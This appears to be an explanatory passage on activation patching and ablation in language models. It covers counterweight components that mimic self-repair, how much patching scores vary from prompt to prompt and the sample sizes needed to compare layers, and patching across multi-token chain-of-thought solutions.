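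This looks like a set of backups that switch on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of it is there all along. They asked four models whether statements were true and varied the strength $\lambda$ of the neurons that carried the verdict, from 1 (normal) to −1 (the value from a statement with the opposite verdict). For each later component $r$, they fitted its contribution to the verdict with a straight line:

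$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the component is a counterweight that already opposes the signal in a normal run. When the signal is weakened, the component opposes it less, which looks like a repair. Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights.

Counterweights may be only part of the explanation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) removed ten heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The standing suppression almost disappeared, as the counterweight account predicts, but backup heads also contributed more. Cutting only the direct connections from the removed heads to the backup heads didn't reproduce this increase, so the loss of direct input alone doesn't explain it.

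For operators, compensation by later components matters most when a patch replaces a single head or block. If later components cancel 60% of a head's effect, the head will look less important than it is, so a low score for layer 13's attention output is weak evidence that the block does little. Patching the whole residual stream reduces this problem, because later layers respond to the source's state much as they did in the source run. Later attention can still counteract the patch by retrieving the receiving prompt's operator again.

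### How far a peak can move

Patching scores also vary from prompt to prompt. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of each connection between components in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. With fast approximations, it often exceeded the mean. The circuits built from approximate scores also changed when the researchers resampled the data. On average, two of these circuits shared only 56% of the connections found in either one.

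Suppose that scores for whole states vary as much as the exact scores did, and that the mean effect is 1.0 at layer 14 and 0.9 at layer 13. If the scores at the two layers were independent, telling them apart at the usual 95% level would take about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\,\sqrt{0.50^2 + 0.45^2}}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 174$$

pairs of prompts. Patching the same pairs at both layers should reduce this number, because a pair that responds strongly at one layer will often do so at the next. Reusing templates increases it. A peak that is slightly higher than its neighbours may therefore say little about which layer matters most.

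Méloux and colleagues recommend resampling the prompts at least 100 times and reporting how much the result changes. For a layer curve, one could report how often each layer is highest. If layer 14 is highest in 55% of the resamples and layer 13 in 40%, "layers 13 and 14" is a better description than "layer 14".

### Answers that take many tokens

Nearly all these experiments measure a single token. A model that writes out its reasoning may select the operator long before it gives the answer. Once it has written "11 − 7", the minus sign is part of the text, and the model can attend to it at every later token. A patch just before the final answer would then be too late to show where the model selected subtraction.

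*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* tried to follow such a process in Qwen2.5-0.5B on simple word problems. The experimenters took head outputs from each token of a written solution and inserted them, one at a time, into a run where the model answered directly, at the position just after "The answer is". Patching any single head did not move the model meaningfully towards its behaviour with written steps, but patching a selected set of heads together, with activations from different parts of the solution, did. Activations from other problems had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce it.

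The inserted states came from a model that had already worked through part of the problem, so they could carry intermediate results as well as operators. To isolate the operator, an experimenter could patch the position just before the model writes "+" or "−" and then let it continue. If it writes "11 + 7 = 18" instead of "11 − 7 = 4", the patch has changed the written operator and kept the operands. But the model can then use the written "+" to compute the answer, so the 18 is no longer evidence that the copied state itself made later layers add.

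Patching every head across a whole solution is also slow. One token took about 30 seconds, even in this very small model, so a solution of 100 tokens would take about 50 minutes.
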